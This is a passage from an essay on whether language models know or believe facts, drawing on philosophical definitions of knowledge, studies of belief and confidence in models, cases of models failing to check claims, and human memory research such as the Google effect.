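The facts were certainly easy to check, and presumably nothing compared the finished text with Shearer's Wikipedia article. But Marcus also assumes, without saying so, that understanding leads to checking, and this is the weak point in his argument. He says himself that people fact-check only "sometimes, when well motivated". A tired journalist, for example, can miss a wrong nationality and still understand what a nationality is.

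Marcus could argue instead that poor understanding best explains the missing check. But other possible explanations include a missing tool, training that penalized searches, a routing system that skipped the search, and false confidence in a memory. Bronder's experiment also counts against his explanation in one small case. Qwen always withdrew an unchecked claim when given contrary evidence, so it could compare the two.

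Marcus has other grounds for his conclusion. He argues that the models learn only which words predict which others, have no database of records, and break the rules of chess despite having read them. Whether or not these arguments are right, the models' failure to check adds little to them.

### Knowing on one account and not on another

Whether a model knows who Shearer is depends partly on the definition of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions to language models in *Defining Knowledge*, and illustrated some of them by asking Llama 3 8B about the fact that platypuses are mammals.

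The strictest definition of knowledge requires a model to be confident of a fact and of everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that contradicts it. Llama answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Those answers contradict each other, so by this standard it didn't know that platypuses are mammals. It did know by a looser definition, which requires only that the relevant consequences be right most of the time. It also met the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because it gave good reasons when asked to explain its answer.

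The contradiction is less clear than the paper suggests, because "mammals don't lay eggs" can be a rough generalization, like "birds fly", and a zoologist might say it in conversation. No person meets the strict definition either, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they know.

Recall failures are a more common example. A model may be able to complete the Wikipedia sentence about Oasis's first gig, but reliably answer plain questions about the gig only when it thinks first. GPT-5 showed this pattern for about a fifth of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

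| What knowing requires | Does the model know where Oasis first played? |
|---|---|
| Giving the right answer however the question is worded | Not unless it thinks first |
| Being disposed to give the right answer in good conditions | Yes, if time to think counts as a good condition |
| Having an internal representation of the fact and using it | Unclear, because the model uses the fact to complete the sentence but not to answer every question |

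The dispositional account is the most permissive, but it is hard to decide which conditions count as good. A prompt containing Shearer's Wikipedia article is an excellent condition for answering a question about him, but it would be odd to say that a model knew his nationality all along because it could have read it there. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a similar problem for interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them makes good sense of its behavior. Some versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs.

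Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54 percent said that language models don't know things now, and 11 percent said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent yes. Philosophers most liked the definition that counts a true belief as knowledge only if it comes from intellectual virtue, which means roughly that the believer reached it by properly aiming at the truth. Computer scientists liked no other definition better.

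On that definition, failing to check sometimes rules out knowledge. Some of Qwen's unsupported claims were true only by luck, so Qwen didn't know those answers on any account that excludes lucky guesses. But a model that reliably recalls a fact has a basis for its answer even if it doesn't look the fact up.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that storing information isn't enough for knowledge. A dictionary carries information about words, and tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A belief is also supposed to be true, so a false one is defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only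 imagines it has not.

Hofweber and colleagues think that a model that has only been through pretraining probably has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. The function of its internal states is to help predict text, and a false representation may do that well. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the further function of being true, which would make them beliefs. They admit one difficulty with this account, since human raters can reward only what they think is true.

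Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system trained to predict text could still be tracking the truth. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. This doesn't refute the more complex argument of Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a pretrained model might build an accurate picture of the world and ask what that picture is for. The dispute matters little for chatbots, since their developers train them further. Shanahan (2024) is more cautious about the word "belief", holding that it isn't always appropriate for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing.

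Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects.
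- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

An earlier probe for truth was over 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so it had been detecting something other than truth. The standard of use is the hard one for hidden knowledge to meet. For example, Gemma's hidden states ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", but nobody has shown that this ranking influenced what Gemma wrote.

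In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) reply that a representation could meet all four standards without being a belief. It might be an acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent without believing it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Researchers have to observe behavior in many contexts to tell the two apart.

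Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did something close to this. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and predicted the other answers from it. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was worded as a bet.

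The study is good evidence that capable models act as if they had fairly coherent beliefs. But the prompt contained the evidence for each judgment, so the study doesn't show whether the same holds for facts that models recall from training.

It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. In a further test, two models wrote several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then gave probabilities after each one. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in those probabilities. If a chatbot calls Shearer American in one conversation and British in another, it may therefore be more accurate to say that each conversation has its own belief than that the chatbot holds contradictory ones.

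Degrees of confidence are even harder to establish. Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that scientists who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally, that models may plausibly have degrees of confidence, and that the usual ways of measuring them could be wrong even if they do. One method is to ask a question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. If a model answers "American" 80 percent of the time and "British" 20 percent at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes the figures to about 94 and 6. The model's weights are the same, so it is hard to believe that it has become more confident. Keeling and Street think the temperature used in training might be a principled choice, but they still see no established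 reason why the count should reflect confidence.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest a definition that avoids counting samples. They take the probabilities of a model's possible replies to "Is it the case that *p*?" and ignore any reply that neither agrees nor disagrees:

Confidence in *p* = P(agree) ÷ [P(agree) + P(disagree)]

If agreement has a probability of 54 percent, disagreement 6 percent and evasive replies 40 percent, the model's confidence is defined as 54 ÷ (54 + 6), or 90 percent. This definition fails for a model that can lie. Where it applies, researchers can test for coherence, for example by checking whether a model's confidence that Shearer is American and its confidence that he isn't add up to 100 percent.

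### Three ways of failing to check

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of the norms of rationality, while a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. This distinction makes it hard to claim both that models understand nothing and that they are irrational. If models have no beliefs, they are arational, and failing to check a fact doesn't make them irrational. "Irrational" could also mean simply that a system works badly, but in that sense the word implies nothing about the system's mind.

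Suppose that models do have beliefs. Some failures to check still result from a defensible policy. An agent with a reliable memory that doesn't search when errors would do little harm will sometimes be wrong. Each error could look foolish to someone who knew the truth, but the agent had no reason to search.

Other failures to check come from misjudging one's own reliability. An overconfident agent may reason perfectly well from a false belief about how reliable it is. Whether it is also irrational depends on the evidence it had. A person who has often been corrected about composers' birthplaces and remains certain of the next one is ignoring evidence. Although a model's developer has a record of its past mistakes, the model itself usually does not, so it is not ignoring evidence in the same way.

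A more serious charge is that Qwen was incoherent. It wrote that Emma's missing value could change the answer, then contradicted this by naming Lucas as "established". Qwen may have accepted that Emma's value was NO in order to give an answer, without believing it. That might be reasonable if the prompt had demanded a name, but the prompt allowed "not established", so Qwen had no need to assume anything.

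This is the clearest case of irrationality among the experiments on checking, and it doesn't depend on how easy the check was. Qwen could have been coherent without making the query by admitting that the question was open. It also lapsed only occasionally. There is more general evidence of incoherence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Freedman and Toni (2025) for the finding that models can't report their confidence in a way that obeys the basic rules of probability. People break those rules too, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, and they still have beliefs.

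Some of these charges may apply to the product rather than the model. Qwen's contradiction was in text the model wrote, so the fault was in the model, or at least in that conversation. Perplexity's denial that the United States had captured Maduro may have come from the software around the model. If so, the product failed, and the denial is weak evidence about whether the model is rational.

A provider that discourages a model from searching to save money or time may be entirely rational, so it should be criticized for carelessness with other people's interests rather than for irrationality. A provider is also responsible for a model's known lapses if it could easily prevent them.

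### People who can't recall, and people who can look it up

People often know things that they can't recall. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, which Brown and McNeill studied experimentally in 1966, a speaker can't produce a word but can often report its meaning and first letter. Sok and colleagues, who based their first-token cues on this research, say a leading explanation is that the connection between the word's meaning and its sound is weak. Hearing the first sound often brings the word back. People can also judge whether they would recognize an answer they can't produce. Hart's 1965 work on this feeling of knowing showed that people do recognize information they had failed to recall.

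A model's failure to recall a fact does not show that it never learned the fact, just as a person can temporarily forget a name they know.

But a person in this state knows they are stuck, whereas a model that fails to recall "American" can go straight on to write "British". Sok and colleagues did find a faint counterpart to being stuck, in that the 16 models' uncertainty about the next token at the start of an answer predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85. But unless training has taught a model to respond to this uncertainty, the software picks a token and continues. The cues also differ somewhat, since a token may be a whole word. Sok and colleagues call the comparison a motivating analogy and don't claim that people and models share a mechanism.

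The internet gives people something like a search tool, and psychologists have studied how it affects memory. In 2011 Sparrow and colleagues published four experiments in *Science*. They reported that people remembered less of the information they expected to have access to later, but better remembered where to find it. They also reported that hard trivia questions made people slower to name the colors of computer-related words, apparently because not knowing an answer made them think of looking it up.

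That last result is the most relevant to checking, but a large replication project failed to reproduce it, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* reports another attempt that found no convincing sign of it. So this experiment doesn't support the idea that people automatically think of searching when they can't answer a question, which is roughly what critics expect a rational machine to do.

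The finding about memory has more support from related work. In *Digital amnesia*, people who took screenshots of artworks remembered them much worse than people who only looked at them. KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence that the internet is making us dumber* reports a 2021 study in which people who searched for information learned less than people who were given it to read, although the searchers found the right material.

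Fisher and colleagues (2015) found that people who had just searched online for explanations rated their own knowledge of unrelated subjects more highly than people who hadn't. They seemed to mistake information they could look up for knowledge they already had. If so, people can misjudge when they need to look something up, and a model's overconfidence doesn't prove that it lacks a mind like theirs.

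The parallel between people and models is limited. People remember less when they expect to be able to look something up, but switching on a search tool doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase what the model has learned. Search access may also have a different effect on willingness to answer in people and models. *Google effects on memory*, a review that combines earlier studies, suggests that people with internet access may be less willing to answer from memory because they would rather search. Mistral Small, by contrast, never used the search tool it had in Wu and colleagues' main test.
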